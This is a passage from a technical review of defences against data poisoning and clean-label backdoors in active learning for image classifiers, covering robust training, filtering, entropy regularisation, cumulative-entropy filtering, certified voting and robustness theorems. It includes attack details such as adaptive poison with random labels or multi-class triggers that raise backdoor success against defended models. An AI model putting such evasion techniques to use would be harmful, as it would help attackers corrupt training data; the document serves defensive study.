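where x is an image, y is its label and L is the loss. A model trained in this way should rely less on faint patterns, including triggers. A larger ε covers stronger patterns but usually lowers accuracy on ordinary images. For the published CIFAR-10 models that the researchers considered, the trade-off was as follows.

| Size of alteration allowed in training (ε) | Accuracy on ordinary images |
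|---|---|
| 0 (standard training) | 95% |
| 0.25 | 92% |
| 0.5 | 90% |
| 1.0 | 81% |

The researchers chose ε = 0.5 and used robust training in every round of retraining. The attack succeeded 15.5% of the time with a weaker trigger and 23.2% with a stronger one, compared with more than 60% under standard training. The test with the stronger trigger used 20 training passes instead of 50, and the researchers expected the success rate to rise by another 1 to 10 points with more training.

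This is a large reduction, but the backdoor survived. If a model with 90% accuracy spread its mistakes evenly over the other nine classes, it would assign about 1% of images from other classes to the attacker's class. The attacker could also succeed more often by using a stronger trigger. The triggers used against the robust model were somewhat visible, so robust training might work better alongside reviewers who look for alterations. The test does not show whether the learner selected fewer triggered images or learned less from each one.

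The defence lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by five points. The researchers did not test it on ImageNet because the published robust models would have lowered accuracy there by at least 20 points. Losses of this size could outweigh the gains from active learning. In the 2025 comparison of selection rules, for instance, the best rule finished less than three points ahead of random selection.

Redgrave and Czajka reduced the loss of accuracy on ordinary images by leaving the important parts of each image unaltered during robust training. The models remained robust to alterations at test time. The method may be less suitable against backdoors, because the model can stay sensitive to faint patterns in the unaltered parts, and an attacker could place a trigger there or spread one across the whole image. They did not test the method on poisoned training data.

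### Does filtering remove what the learner needs?

Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues object that an anomaly filter would discard the novel examples a model needs. The objection is especially serious when developers use active learning to adapt a deployed model to new kinds of data, because almost everything useful in the pool may then look unusual. Zhi and colleagues describe this as one of two common uses of active learning.

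But examples can be anomalous in several ways, and useful examples and poison don't share all of them. The comparison below is based on how the attacks work, not on a direct experiment.

| What the defender measures | Useful new examples | Clean-label backdoor poison |
|---|---|---|
| The current model's uncertainty | Usually high | High, because the attacker aims for it |
| Distance from trusted images of the same class | Often large | Often small |
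| An unusual feature shared by many examples | Sometimes present | Present if the attacker reuses one trigger |
| Whether that feature appears with only one label | Often not, if the cause is fog or a new camera | Yes, if there is one target class |
| Who supplied the examples | Often many sources | Possibly only a few |

A filter based on uncertainty has the problem the researchers describe, since it would discard the examples the selection rule has just chosen. A distance filter could be worse, because it might discard photographs taken in fog and keep ordinary-looking ones with a faint trigger. The dog-breed experiments by Stojnić and colleagues also support the objection, because the filter was least reliable on the images the networks disagreed about most.

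The objection is weaker for detectors that look for a repeated feature tied to one label. Fog affects cars, ships and trucks, whereas a trigger for the class "ship" appears only on ships in the training data. Yuan and colleagues and Hou and colleagues use related differences inside a trained model in their detectors, but they tested them on ordinary datasets.

Some useful examples would still look like poison. If a manufacturer releases a new ship with an unfamiliar hull, many photographs may share a new feature and the label "ship". A detector could flag the whole group, and removing it would stop the model from learning the new design. A reviewer who saw the group together, with the shared feature highlighted, could probably tell a hull from a pattern laid over the image. This would be easier than finding a faint trigger in a single photograph, but the reviewer would depend on the detector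 to locate the feature correctly.

The defender can also hold back flagged examples, rather than delete them, until someone has checked the group or its source. This delays learning but keeps the data and the labels already paid for. The delay matters most when the model needs to adapt quickly, and an attacker could lengthen it by submitting harmless but unusual images to keep reviewers busy.

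## Entropy regularisation and other changes to training

Entropy regularisation changes how the model trains but doesn't change the selection rule or the selected examples. When Zhi and colleagues proposed it as a defence, they cited *Regularizing Neural Networks by Penalizing Confident Output Distributions* (Pereyra, Tucker and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the method to make ordinary classifiers more accurate. No published work appears to test it in poisoned active learning, so the case for it rests on the mathematics of the loss and on experiments with ordinary training.

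### The confidence penalty and label smoothing

A classifier normally trains on the cross-entropy loss, −log p(y | x), where p(y | x) is the probability that the model gives to the correct class y. This loss keeps falling as the probability approaches 1, so training pushes the model towards complete confidence in its training labels. Pereyra and colleagues subtract a multiple of the prediction's entropy:

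loss = −log p(y | x) − β H(p).

The confidence penalty gives confident predictions a higher loss because they have low entropy, and β sets the strength of the penalty. On MNIST, a network trained with dropout, another common regulariser, gave probabilities close to 0 or 1, while one trained with the confidence penalty gave probabilities spread over the range in between.

Label smoothing has a similar effect but changes the labels. With K classes and smoothing ε, the target probability is 1 − ε + ε/K for the correct class and ε/K for each of the others. Both methods pull the prediction p towards the uniform distribution u by penalising the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two. Label smoothing uses D(u‖p), and the confidence penalty uses D(p‖u). Label smoothing penalises near-zero probabilities much more strongly, because D(u‖p) grows without limit as any class's probability approaches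 zero, while D(p‖u) never exceeds log K.

Both methods made the classifiers slightly more accurate. On CIFAR-10 without data augmentation, the error fell from 7.04% to 6.77% with the penalty and to 6.89% with label smoothing. The best penalty strength, β, was 0.1 on CIFAR-10 and 1.0 on MNIST. The table gives the calculated prediction that minimises each loss for one training example with ten classes. For the penalty, the correct class's probability p solves β log[9p / (1 − p)] = 1/p.

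| Training loss | Probability of the correct class | Entropy (maximum 2.30) |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy alone | Approaches 1 | Approaches 0 |
| Confidence penalty, β = 0.1 | 0.9996 | 0.0045 |
| Label smoothing, ε = 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| Confidence penalty, β = 1 | 0.48 | 1.84 |

A defender who copied the CIFAR-10 setting would barely change the scores of examples that the model fits well. Raising them noticeably would require a much larger β, but Pereyra and colleagues found that larger values worsened results on CIFAR-10. They also describe a version that penalises only predictions with entropy below a chosen threshold. With a large enough β, this version would let a defender set a minimum entropy directly.

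### Does softening change the ranking?

Raising the scores of clean examples might make a crafted one stand out less. When the learner selects from a pool, this helps only if clean examples move above poisoned ones in the ranking. With two classes, softening every prediction equally can't change that ranking.

With three or more classes, it can. The next table gives the entropy of three invented predictions before and after each of two adjustments. Squaring the probabilities and rescaling them to add up to 1 makes a prediction sharper. Mixing the prediction with the uniform distribution, 70% to 30%, makes it softer.

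| Adjustment | X: 0.50, 0.50, 0 | Y: 0.60, 0.20, 0.20 | Z: 0.76, 0.12, 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.693 | 0.950 | 0.717 |
| Squared and rescaled | 0.693 | 0.600 | 0.224 |
| Mixed with the uniform distribution | 0.949 | 1.025 | 0.913 |

Before any adjustment, an entropy learner ranks Y above X. Squaring the probabilities reverses that order, because it leaves X's exact tie unchanged and sharpens the other predictions. Taking square roots has the opposite effect, so softening a sharp model this way would move Y and Z above X. Mixing moves X above Z, because it adds the most entropy to X, which had no probability on its third class.

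The two kinds of softening can therefore change the ranking in opposite directions, and one may help the attacker. Many of the images tuned by Zhi and colleagues probably had predictions like Y, with one leading class and the rest of the probability spread out, since margin learners selected far fewer of them than entropy learners did. Softening by square roots would move such images above clean images whose probability is split mainly between two classes. Mixing would rank the clean images higher, but only for an entropy learner. It shrinks every margin by the same factor and keeps the images' top probabilities in the same order, so margin and least-confidence learners would select the same images as before.

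Neither kind of softening affects an example to which the model gives equal probability for every class, so that example stays at the top of the ranking. An attacker who can read the regularised model can also run the same search on it, because the search needs only the model's scores. Regularisation would stop this attacker only if it made high-entropy images harder to find, and nobody has measured whether it does.

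### What happens in trained models

A real network does not soften all its predictions by the same formula. *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification* (Xia, Laurent and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence on how training changes the ranking. In selective classification, a model answers only when it is confident and passes the other cases to a person. An active learner also passes its uncertain cases to a person, and a least-confidence learner chooses them using the main score in these experiments, the largest class probability.

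Xia and colleagues found that label smoothing made this ranking worse in image classification on ImageNet and in labelling the pixels of street scenes, and that stronger smoothing made it worse still. When they allowed at most 1% errors among the accepted answers, the smoothed ImageNet models could accept almost no images, although smoothing sometimes made the models slightly more accurate overall. In theory, label smoothing should not affect the ranking, since it lowers the largest target probability for every example without changing the order.

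They attribute this to label smoothing's gradients, which push down the model's top score more when its prediction is likely to be right than when it is likely to be wrong. This makes the model relatively less confident in its correct predictions and relatively more confident in its mistakes.

This could keep some poisoned images from being selected if the model gets most clean images right and the poisoned ones wrong, because the clean images it gets right would move up the ranking. But the clean images it gets wrong would move down with the poisoned ones, and those are often the ones most worth labelling. Any protection would come from making selection worse, much as it does with random selection. Normalising the model's raw scores after training repaired most of the damage in these experiments, and would presumably remove the protection too.

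The same study distinguishes ranking from calibration, which is the match between a model's stated confidence and its actual accuracy. Label smoothing can improve calibration while making the ranking worse, so better calibration is not evidence that a model will select less poison.

### Where the penalty might help selection

Entropy regularisation is more likely to work with a learner that draws examples at random in proportion to their entropy, because the size of the scores then affects selection. If clean images in the pool had the same entropy as training images that the model fits well, label smoothing of 0.1 would give them an entropy of 0.50. A poisoned image could then be at most 4.6 times as likely to be drawn as one of these clean images. With a confidence penalty of β = 0.1, it could be about 500 times as likely. With β = 1, the ratio would be only 1.25, but the learner would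 be choosing almost uniformly at random and would lose most of the benefit of active learning.

The defender would therefore have to choose a penalty strong enough to limit the attacker's advantage but weak enough that selection still favours informative clean examples.

In the experiments by Zhi and colleagues, the entropy learner selected almost all of its poison in the first round, using a model that was already deployed. A penalty that began with the first retraining would come too late, so the defender would have to retrain the deployed model with the penalty before using it to score any of the new data.

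This retraining could make the penalty look more effective than it is. Zhi and colleagues found that their poison lost its advantage on a model with different random starting weights, so poison tuned to the old model might fail on any retrained one. To test the penalty fairly, researchers would need to retrain the model with and without it, then tune the poison separately to each version. They would also need to report both how much poison the learner selected and how often the backdoor worked, because regularisation could affect either.

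### Learning less from selected poison

Even if regularisation doesn't keep poison out, it might weaken what the model learns from it. The gradient suggests that the confidence penalty would do little at first. For class i, the penalty adds this term to the gradient for the model's raw score:

−β p_i (−log p_i − H).

When every class has the same probability, −log p_i equals H, so the term is zero. The attacker's ideal example has maximum entropy, so it initially changes the model exactly as it would without the penalty. With ten classes, label smoothing of 0.1 reduces the initial push towards the correct class only from 0.90 to 0.81. Both methods act mainly after the model has become confident, and by then it may have learned the trigger.

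Few experiments have tested this point. *Be Careful What You Smooth For* (2023) tests label smoothing against two backdoors in a network trained on ten ImageNet classes. The attacker poisoned 10% of the images and gave them false labels. Attacks on active learning usually poison a smaller share of the data and use correct labels. The test also did not involve selecting which data to label.

Researchers have studied L2 and L1 regularisation under poisoning in more detail. These methods penalise large weights rather than confident predictions. L2 regularisation adds a multiple of the sum of the squared weights to the loss. *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning* (Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the effect of L2 regularisation with 16 training points per class and one poisoned point. The poisoned point moved the classifier's boundary a long way without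 regularisation, but barely moved it when L2 regularisation was strong.

Their main experiments used pairs of classes from MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, with 5,000 training examples each. The attacker knew everything about the system and replaced up to 35% of the training data with mislabelled examples tuned to raise the overall error. The researchers compared several ways of setting the strength of regularisation:

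- With no regularisation, or a strength chosen on clean data, the error rose sharply under attack.
- A large fixed strength limited the damage but made the model less accurate when there was no attack, especially on CIFAR-10.
- A strength tuned on 500 to 1,000 trusted examples kept the error low without an attack and let it rise only moderately under one.

The tuned regularisation strength increased as the attacker added more poison, then levelled off. Regularisation helped small neural networks even more than linear classifiers. More trusted data did not always help, partly because the attacker in these experiments could see the trusted examples and use them to design better poison.

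A defender could tune β in the same way, but this would not help much against a backdoor. The method works because the poison raises the error on trusted examples, which leads the defender to regularise more. A successful backdoor leaves that error almost unchanged, so the tuning would choose the strength that suits clean data. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues studied only attacks on overall accuracy and left targeted attacks to future work. Müller and Böttinger's attack lowers overall accuracy, but much of the harm may come from using the labelling budget on useless images, and changing the loss does not recover that budget. An active learner may also have far fewer than 500 trusted examples.

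Regularisation can interfere with other defences too. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues cite earlier work on linear classifiers in which stronger L2 regularisation sometimes made outlier detectors less effective. A defender who uses both should therefore test them together.

### Adversarial retraining in active learning

Of these changes to training, only the adversarial retraining of Lin and colleagues has been tested in a poisoned active learner that chooses its own examples. It adds slightly altered copies of the labelled images to the training set. The researchers made some copies with two standard attack algorithms and others by adding random noise. They left out a third, stronger algorithm because it ran too slowly.

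The complete method needed about half as many labels as random selection, with or without the poisoning attack. The number it needed also varied less between runs. Without an attack, it needed between 462 and 672 labels, while random selection needed between 608 and 1,536.

These numbers do not show what adversarial retraining contributes, because the method also selects diverse images and sends suspicious batches to extra labellers, and Lin and colleagues did not test the parts separately. A useful comparison would train with and without the altered copies while keeping the selection rule and label checks fixed.

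Adversarial retraining could also increase the number of poisoned images. If the learner selects a clean-label image with a trigger, the altered copies will probably contain the trigger too. The share of poisoned images stays the same if every labelled image gets the same number of copies. The alterations might weaken a faint trigger, or they might teach the model to recognise it under more conditions. The evidence for adversarially robust training is better because Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues tested it and measured how often the backdoor worked.

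### Poison becomes less uncertain during training

*Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy* (Zhao and Wressnegger, 2026) proposes a newer defence that trains only on the high-entropy examples in a labelled dataset containing poison. Zhi and colleagues' attack on active learning works because poisoned images have high entropy, so this defence might be expected to keep them.

A poisoned image's entropy depends on when the model measures it. An active learner scores the image before it has trained on the trigger, and the attacker can make the prediction uncertain at that point. Once training begins, the model usually learns the trigger quickly, because one simple pattern repeatedly predicts the same label. The poisoned images soon have low entropy, while difficult clean images keep high entropy for longer.

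This supports the explanation that Zhi and colleagues' learners selected few additional poisoned examples after the first round because the model had already learned the trigger. If that explanation is right, choosing the first batch at random might only delay the attack.

One entropy reading is not enough to separate the two groups. On CIFAR-10 with 5% of the images poisoned, subsets chosen at a single point in training often contained a lot of poison, and the gap between poisoned and clean images shrank towards the end. Zhao and Wressnegger therefore average the entropy over many passes through the data:

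1. They train a model on all the data for ten passes and use its average entropy to decide how many examples to keep.
2. In each of the next 40 passes, they train on all the data and then train again on the more uncertain examples with heavily smoothed labels, which keeps those examples uncertain.
3. After each pass, they rescale the entropies so that the lowest in the dataset is 0 and the highest is 1.
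4. They average each example's rescaled entropies, keep the examples with the highest averages and train a new model on them from scratch.

Across eight attacks on CIFAR-10, average attack success fell from at least 95% to 1.8%, and accuracy stayed at 94.4%. The highest remaining success rate was 5.7%. Only one of the eight was a clean-label attack, which poisoned half of the target class. The method removed all of that poison, and its success rate fell to 0.9%.

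The defence still worked when the attacker chose difficult images. In one test, the attacker placed triggers on the 5% of images with the highest average entropy. This was somewhat similar to the attack by Zhi and colleagues, which started from images that the network was unsure about. With the defence, the attack success rate was between 1.3% and 11.7%, depending on the trigger. The clean images had been hard to learn, but the trigger and its false label gave the model an easier pattern.

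### Poison that stays uncertain

An attacker who knows about this defence could try to make the trigger harder to learn. Zhao and Wressnegger tested this by giving random labels to some of the poisoned images. The table gives the attack success rate without the defence, then with it. IAB uses a different trigger for each image, and Adaptive Blend is designed to make the model's internal representations of poisoned images resemble those of clean ones.

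| Attack | 10% random labels | 30% random labels | 50% random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 99.3% → 3.4% | 92.0% → 6.6% | 73.2% → 16.6% |
| WaNet | 90.5% → 3.3% | 80.9% → 3.4% | 78.6% → 8.7% |
| IAB | 98.8% → 5.7% | 89.5% → 9.8% | 71.3% → 30.0% |
| Adaptive Blend | 65.6% → 13.9% | 34.4% → 15.9% | 33.1% → 15.7% |

Random labels made the attacks weaker against an undefended model, partly because with 50% random labels, little more than half of the poisoned images still had the attacker's label. The remaining poison was also harder to learn, so the model stayed uncertain about it for longer and more of it got past the defence. The attacker's best choice therefore depends on whether the model is defended. Against a defended model, random labels raised IAB's success rate from 1.2% to 30.0%. The defence still helped in every case, but a backdoor that works 30% of the time is serious.

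An attacker on an active learner can't normally choose random labels, because the labeller supplies correct ones. But the attacker could put the trigger on images of several classes and let the labeller label each one correctly. The trigger would then appear with several labels, which might keep the model uncertain about it for longer. It would also hide the surplus of one class that a defender could otherwise find by counting labels. However, the extra images would compete with the useful poison for places in the batch and weaken the link between the trigger and the target class.

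### Using the method in an active learner

Zhao and Wressnegger's method needs labels, so an active learner could apply it only after paying to have a batch labelled, and would then discard some of those labels. On CIFAR-10, the method kept about 55% of the images. In a test closer to active learning, the attacker first reduced CIFAR-10 to its most informative half and then poisoned that half. The method kept about 76% of those images, cut attack success from 72–98% to 1–4%, and lowered accuracy by one to two percentage points.

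That dataset still had 25,000 images, many more than a typical active learner has labelled. The method also assumes that poison is much rarer than clean data. That would not hold for Zhi and colleagues' first batch unless the defender added it to earlier labelled data. Very rare poison is also harder to separate, and slightly more got through when 1% of the data was poisoned, although attack success stayed below 5%.

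Keeping the most uncertain examples could preserve the poison from Müller and Böttinger's attack. A classifier on a frozen feature extractor can never become confident about their colliding images, so averaging entropy over training would rank these images near the top. A filter that removes hard-to-learn examples, like the one in the *Smart Cuts* experiments, might keep a backdoor that the model learns quickly. A defender worried about both attacks would have to filter out both the hardest and the easiest examples, and would lose more clean data.

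Entropy regularisation could also make this kind of detection less reliable. Xia and colleagues found that label smoothing lowers confidence most on predictions that are likely to be correct. Once a model has learned a trigger, its predictions on the poisoned training images match their labels, so smoothing every label could raise the entropy of these predictions, bringing it closer to that of predictions on difficult clean images. Zhao and Wressnegger avoid this by smoothing only the labels of the more uncertain examples, which widens the entropy gap between the two groups. A defender who regularises the model that selects examples may therefore do better to inspect those examples with a separate model trained without entropy regularisation.

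## What theorems guarantee

A theorem can cover every attack within a stated budget, such as any change to 1% of the pool, including attacks not yet invented, whereas an experiment covers only the attacks that the researchers tried. However, the theorem requires assumptions about the data and the model that deep networks rarely meet. None of the results below concerns the three defences exactly as Zhi and colleagues proposed them, but several are relevant to randomised selection and detection.

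### Answering only where the plausible classifiers agree

*Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2022) studies a learner that, for each test input, either declines to answer or outputs a label and a robustness level η. The label is guaranteed to be correct if the attacker has corrupted at most a fraction η of the training data and some classifier in a class fixed in advance labels all the clean data correctly. The guarantee holds even when the attacker knows the test input and can change both the inputs and the labels of the corrupted examples, so it also covers clean-label poisoning.

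The proof assumes that the attacker changed at most ηm of the m training examples, so h* makes at most ηm mistakes on the corrupted data. The learner keeps every classifier in H with at most ηm mistakes, including h*. If these classifiers all give x the same label, that label is correct. If they disagree, the learner abstains.

The active version labels only part of a corrupted pool:

1. The learner goes through the pool in order, starting with every classifier in H.
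2. It requests a label only when the remaining classifiers disagree about the example.
3. It drops any classifier that has made more than ηm mistakes on the requested labels.
4. At the end, it answers wherever the remaining classifiers agree.

Let B(h*, r) be the set of classifiers that differ from h* on at most a fraction r of the clean data. Theorem 5.1 states that, whatever the attacker does within the budget, the learner answers correctly for every x in

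Agree(B(h*, 2η)),

the inputs on which all those classifiers agree. No learner with this kind of guarantee can cover more, even if it sees every label. If another classifier differs from h* on 2η of the data, the attacker can relabel half of those examples, and the result fits either classifier equally well.

With high probability, the number of labels is at most about θηm + θd, ignoring logarithmic factors. Here d is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that H can label in every possible way. The disagreement coefficient θ is the largest value, over all r above a small minimum, of

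Pr[some classifier in B(h*, r) disagrees with h* about x] / r.

When θ is small, the classifiers close to h* all differ from it in the same small region, so the learner needs labels only there.

For example, suppose the inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, everything above 0.5 is positive, and H contains every possible cut-off. Cut-offs within r of the true one disagree only between 0.5 − r and 0.5 + r, so θ = 2. With a pool of 1,000 and an allowance of ten corrupted examples, the learner keeps any cut-off that appears to make at most ten mistakes, and the attacker can hide at most ten more. Every remaining cut-off therefore lies within 20 examples of the true one, between about 0.48 and 0.52. The table gives calculated averages.

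| Corrupted examples allowed for | Labels requested if the pool is clean | Inputs certain to get a correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 | Nearly all, but only without an attack |
| 10 | 105 | 96% |
| 50 | 334 | 80% |

Allowing for 1% poison multiplies the number of labels the learner needs by about seven, but that is still only about a tenth of the labels in the pool. This advantage disappears as poison becomes more common, because an attacker who can predict the learner's requests can make the first ηm requests all fall on corrupted examples. Similarly, the entropy learner that Zhi and colleagues attacked had about 45 poisoned images in its first 100.

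The guarantee weakens as the number of input dimensions, d, grows. For linear classifiers on data spread evenly over a ball, θ is at most π√d. Balcan and colleagues calculate that with 1% poison and plenty of data, the learner is confident on over 80% of inputs in nine dimensions. By the same formula, the guaranteed share falls to zero at about 230 dimensions, fewer than the 784 pixels in an MNIST digit.

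Deep networks are even further from what the theorems cover. To check an input, the defender can add many copies of it to the training data with one label, find the lowest achievable training error, and then do the same with the other label. The learner answers only if the two errors differ. A large network can usually fit either label without making any other mistakes, so this learner would abstain almost everywhere. Backdoor attacks exploit the same flexibility, because clean data hardly constrain how a network classifies an image such as a truck with a strange wave pattern, and an ordinary network labels the image instead of abstaining.

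Theorem 5.3 covers a learner that draws examples at random from the pool and then decides which of them to label. The attacker can corrupt the pool but cannot foresee the draws. The learner then uses about θd(η + ε)²/ε² labels, where ε is the accuracy target, and this number does not grow with the size of the pool. The region of certain answers is smaller, because all classifiers within 5η + 2ε of h* must agree. In the cut-off example with 1% poison, the region would cover slightly less than 90% of inputs instead of 96%. The guarantee also has a small chance of failing.

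This theorem is the closest of these to randomised acquisition and resembles the design in which the learner ranks only a random part of the pool, but its learner selects by disagreement within H rather than by one model's entropy. For the smallest pool that Theorem 5.1 allows at a given accuracy, the predictable learner needs about as many labels as the randomised one, so randomness saves labels mainly in larger pools.

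### Corrupted labels in a stream

*Corruption Robust Active Learning* (Chen, Du and Jamieson, 2021) drops the assumption that a perfect classifier exists. In its setting, the learner receives a stream of n inputs drawn from a fixed distribution. The attacker can change the labels but not the inputs, and must plan every change before the stream begins. If c_t is the largest change in any input's label probability at step t, the total corruption is C = c₁ + … + c_n.

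A standard algorithm for this setting, RobustCAL, requests a label when the remaining classifiers disagree and permanently drops those that do clearly worse than the best. A slightly more lenient version still works if, at each of a series of checkpoints, no more than an eighth of the inputs so far have been corrupted. But an attacker who corrupts the early labels and then stops can make the learner drop the best classifier, even if the total corruption is small.

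Their own algorithm, CALruption, never drops a classifier. It requests the label of x with a probability q(x), which is high where the best-looking classifiers disagree and low, but not zero, where only poor-looking ones do. It weights each observed mistake by 1/q(x) to make up for the labels it did not request, and uses a robust average to limit the effect of extreme values. As clean labels accumulate, the effect of the early corruption fades. If R* is the error of the best classifier in H, the final classifier h satisfies, with high probability,

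R(h) − R* ≤ ε + 24C/n.

If θ is constant, the learner needs about (R*)²n + log n + C labels, ignoring logarithmic factors. The number of extra labels is therefore roughly proportional to the corruption, C.

The bound is loose in practice. If the attacker completely corrupts the labels at 1% of the steps, the bound allows up to 24 percentage points of extra error. For ε = 0.1, the constants in the theorem require more than 70 million unlabelled examples. The algorithm also compares every pair of classifiers in H, which is impossible for neural networks. Still, the proof gives a reason to keep requesting some labels for examples that the current model appears to classify with high confidence, as the mixed rules of David Miller and colleagues do.

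The guarantee does not cover clean-label poison, because the theorem assumes that the inputs come from the clean distribution and the attacker's crafted images do not. Applying the bound anyway would give the same accuracy as on clean data, because C is zero when the labeller is honest, no matter how many crafted images are added.

*Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (Heinzler, 2025), a master's thesis at ETH Zurich, examines the opposite case, in which the labels are correct but an attacker can insert any number of inputs into a stream. The learner predicts a label or abstains, then sees the correct label. All wrong predictions count as errors, as do abstentions on genuine inputs, but abstentions on inserted inputs do not. Building on Goel et al. (2023), Heinzler gives error bounds similar to those for clean random data. The bounds require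 either knowledge of the clean input distribution or a class of classifiers with a suitable structure. Because the learner receives every label, the attacker does not have to get past a selection rule.

*Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (2026) proves that a learner that knows what clean inputs look like can bring its error down to about η when an attacker arbitrarily corrupts a fraction η of the data. An active learner cannot get this knowledge from a poisoned pool, but older unlabelled data from a trusted source might provide some of it. Such data cost much less than labels and could also serve as the reference for an anomaly detector.

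### What randomness gains against a targeted attack

*Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues, 2025) analyses an attacker who sees the whole training set and one test example, then changes up to a fraction η of the training examples to make the learner get that test example wrong. The paper does not assume that H contains a perfect classifier. Under this attack, the best possible learner's error is about √(dη) higher than that of the best classifier in H, ignoring logarithmic factors.

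To achieve this, the learner must make random choices. Hanneke and colleagues had already shown that an attacker can push the error of any deterministic learner close to 100% with very little poisoned data.

Suppose a learner sees 10,000 tosses of a fair coin and must guess one more toss. The number of heads is usually within 100 of 5,000, so an attacker who can change 100 tosses can nearly always reverse the majority. A learner that guesses the majority will then be wrong almost every time, instead of half the time. A learner that guesses the majority of 100 tosses drawn at random is much harder to influence. If the attacker changes 100 heads to tails, this learner's probability of guessing heads falls only from about 50% to 42%.

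For more general classes, the learner picks a classifier h at random with probability proportional to

exp(−t L(h)),

where L(h) is the share of training examples that h gets wrong. Changing a fraction η of the examples changes each L(h) by at most η, and so changes each classifier's probability by a factor of at most e^(2tη). A large t favours accurate classifiers but makes the choice easier to steer. With N classifiers, t = √(log N / η) balances the two effects. For infinite classes, the learner first uses a small random subsample to choose a finite set of representative classifiers.

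Chornomaz and colleagues show how to convert any random learner into one that does at least as well even if the attacker sees its random choices before choosing the poison. The new learner draws a number r between 0 and 1 and answers "heads" if r is below the original learner's probability of answering "heads". If poison lowers that probability from 0.50 to 0.42, the answer changes only when r falls between the two values, which happens 8% of the time. An attacker who sees r knows whether the attack will work but cannot make it work more often.

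This guarantee relies on the test example coming from a distribution that was fixed before the learner drew r. A backdoor attacker chooses inputs with a trigger, which do not come from that distribution, so the theorem does not cover them. The theorem's constants are also too large for practical use. Even for d = 1, the upper bound on the extra error is below 100% only if the attacker corrupts fewer than about four examples in a million.

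The result supports randomised learners, but it does not prove that randomised acquisition works. The theorem's learner has all the labels and picks its classifier at random. Randomised acquisition instead picks at random which examples to label, and the training that follows may still react strongly to a few poisoned ones. The SVHN backdoor of Zhi and colleagues, for example, worked even under random selection. The same sensitivity prevented Chornomaz and colleagues from relying on plain subsampling beyond the coin problem, since standard learners can change their answers after a few targeted changes to the data.

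The result about visible random choices does not carry over either. If a learner randomly chooses in advance which upload slots to consider, an attacker who sees the choice before adding the poison can put all the poison in those slots. The defender should therefore keep the choice secret until the pool is closed.

### Finding fake accounts with few labels

Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Active Learning on Adversarially Corrupted Graphs*, used labels to find the attacker's additions rather than to train a classifier. They considered a graph, such as a social network with n real accounts. The attacker adds up to n fake accounts, which can link freely to each other but to at most b real accounts. A labeller can tell whether a given account is fake. The learner must sort the accounts into real and fake, misclassifying at most a fraction γ of them.

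The frontier of a group is the set of accounts outside it that link into it. The frontier of the fake accounts contains at most b accounts, however many fake accounts there are. A graph's vertex expansion measures how small a frontier can be relative to the sizes of the group and the rest of the graph. If the real network expands well, every large group of real accounts has a large frontier. Any large group with a small frontier must then be almost entirely fake or almost entirely real.

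The algorithm searches for such a group and labels a few random accounts inside and outside it to find out which side is fake. It removes the fake side and repeats the search on the rest. Finding the best group exactly is computationally infeasible in general, so the algorithm uses an approximation. With failure probability δ, the number of labels it needs is about

(1/γ) × (log(1/δ) + b√(log n)),

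up to logarithmic factors in 1/γ.

The label cost therefore grows in proportion to b, while the graph's expansion limits how large b can be. If F is the smallest frontier of any large group of real accounts, the theorem requires b to be at most a constant times

γ⁶F / (log³(1/γ) √(log n)).

A network with bottlenecks has a small F, so the theorem tolerates few links to fake accounts. It tolerates more in a well-connected network, but the learner then needs more labels to deal with them. The condition is very strict. For 10% errors, γ⁶ is one millionth, so unless the unspecified constant is large, F would have to be in the millions to allow even one link between a real account and a fake one.

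This approach resembles anomaly detection on groups of examples, with a few labels to confirm a suspicion. But it needs a labeller who recognises fakes, and correctly naming the object in a clean-label image does not show whether the image is fake. A pool of images also has no ready-made graph. A defender could link images that share an uploader or have similar features, but the attacker might be able to influence those links.

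### Voting over separate subsets

Certified defences based on voting do apply to deep networks. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, split the training set into k parts, trained a network on each and let the networks vote. A hash function, a fixed rule such as one based on the sum of an image's pixel values, assigns each example to a part. Adding or removing one example therefore changes at most one vote. If the winning class has n₁ votes and the runner-up has n₂, the result cannot change until the attacker has added or removed more than

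(n₁ − n₂) / 2

examples, rounded down, with a small adjustment for ties. The 2 is there because one changed vote can take a vote from the winner and give it to the runner-up.

The method guaranteed that predictions for at least half of the test images would stay the same despite more than 500 insertions on MNIST, but only up to nine on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that such guarantees also cover backdoors, provided the trigger alone does not fool networks trained on clean data. Levine and Feizi certified robustness to many more changes with a variant in which all the networks share the unlabelled data, but it assumes the attacker changes only labels, so it does not cover a poisoned pool.

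The proof requires that an example's part depend only on the example itself. In active learning, whether an example is in the training set also depends on the other examples. Suppose a learner labels 100 examples in each of ten rounds. If one poisoned example displaces a clean one in the first round, the retrained model might select entirely different examples in the other nine. The labelled sets with and without the poison would then differ by 2 + 2 × 900 = 1,802 examples. The certificate still holds for changes to the labelled set, but it no longer limits the effect of a poisoned example in the pool.

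A defender could restore the guarantee by splitting the pool before selecting any examples. Each part would have its own model, selection rule and fixed share of the labelling budget, and the models would vote at the end. One poisoned example could then affect only one model's selections. Levine and Feizi's proof allows any deterministic procedure for training a classifier on a part, which includes active learning if the labeller always gives the same example the same label. They did not test the method with active learning. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) extends the voting method to data that include a trusted portion, which suggests that all the models could share the learner's trusted starting labels.

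The main obstacle is the number of labels. To certify a prediction against 50 added examples, the winning class needs a lead of at least 100 votes, which requires at least 100 models. With a budget of 1,000 labels, each model would get ten, or about one per class in a ten-class task. Altering an existing example counts as one removal and one insertion, which doubles the number of models needed.

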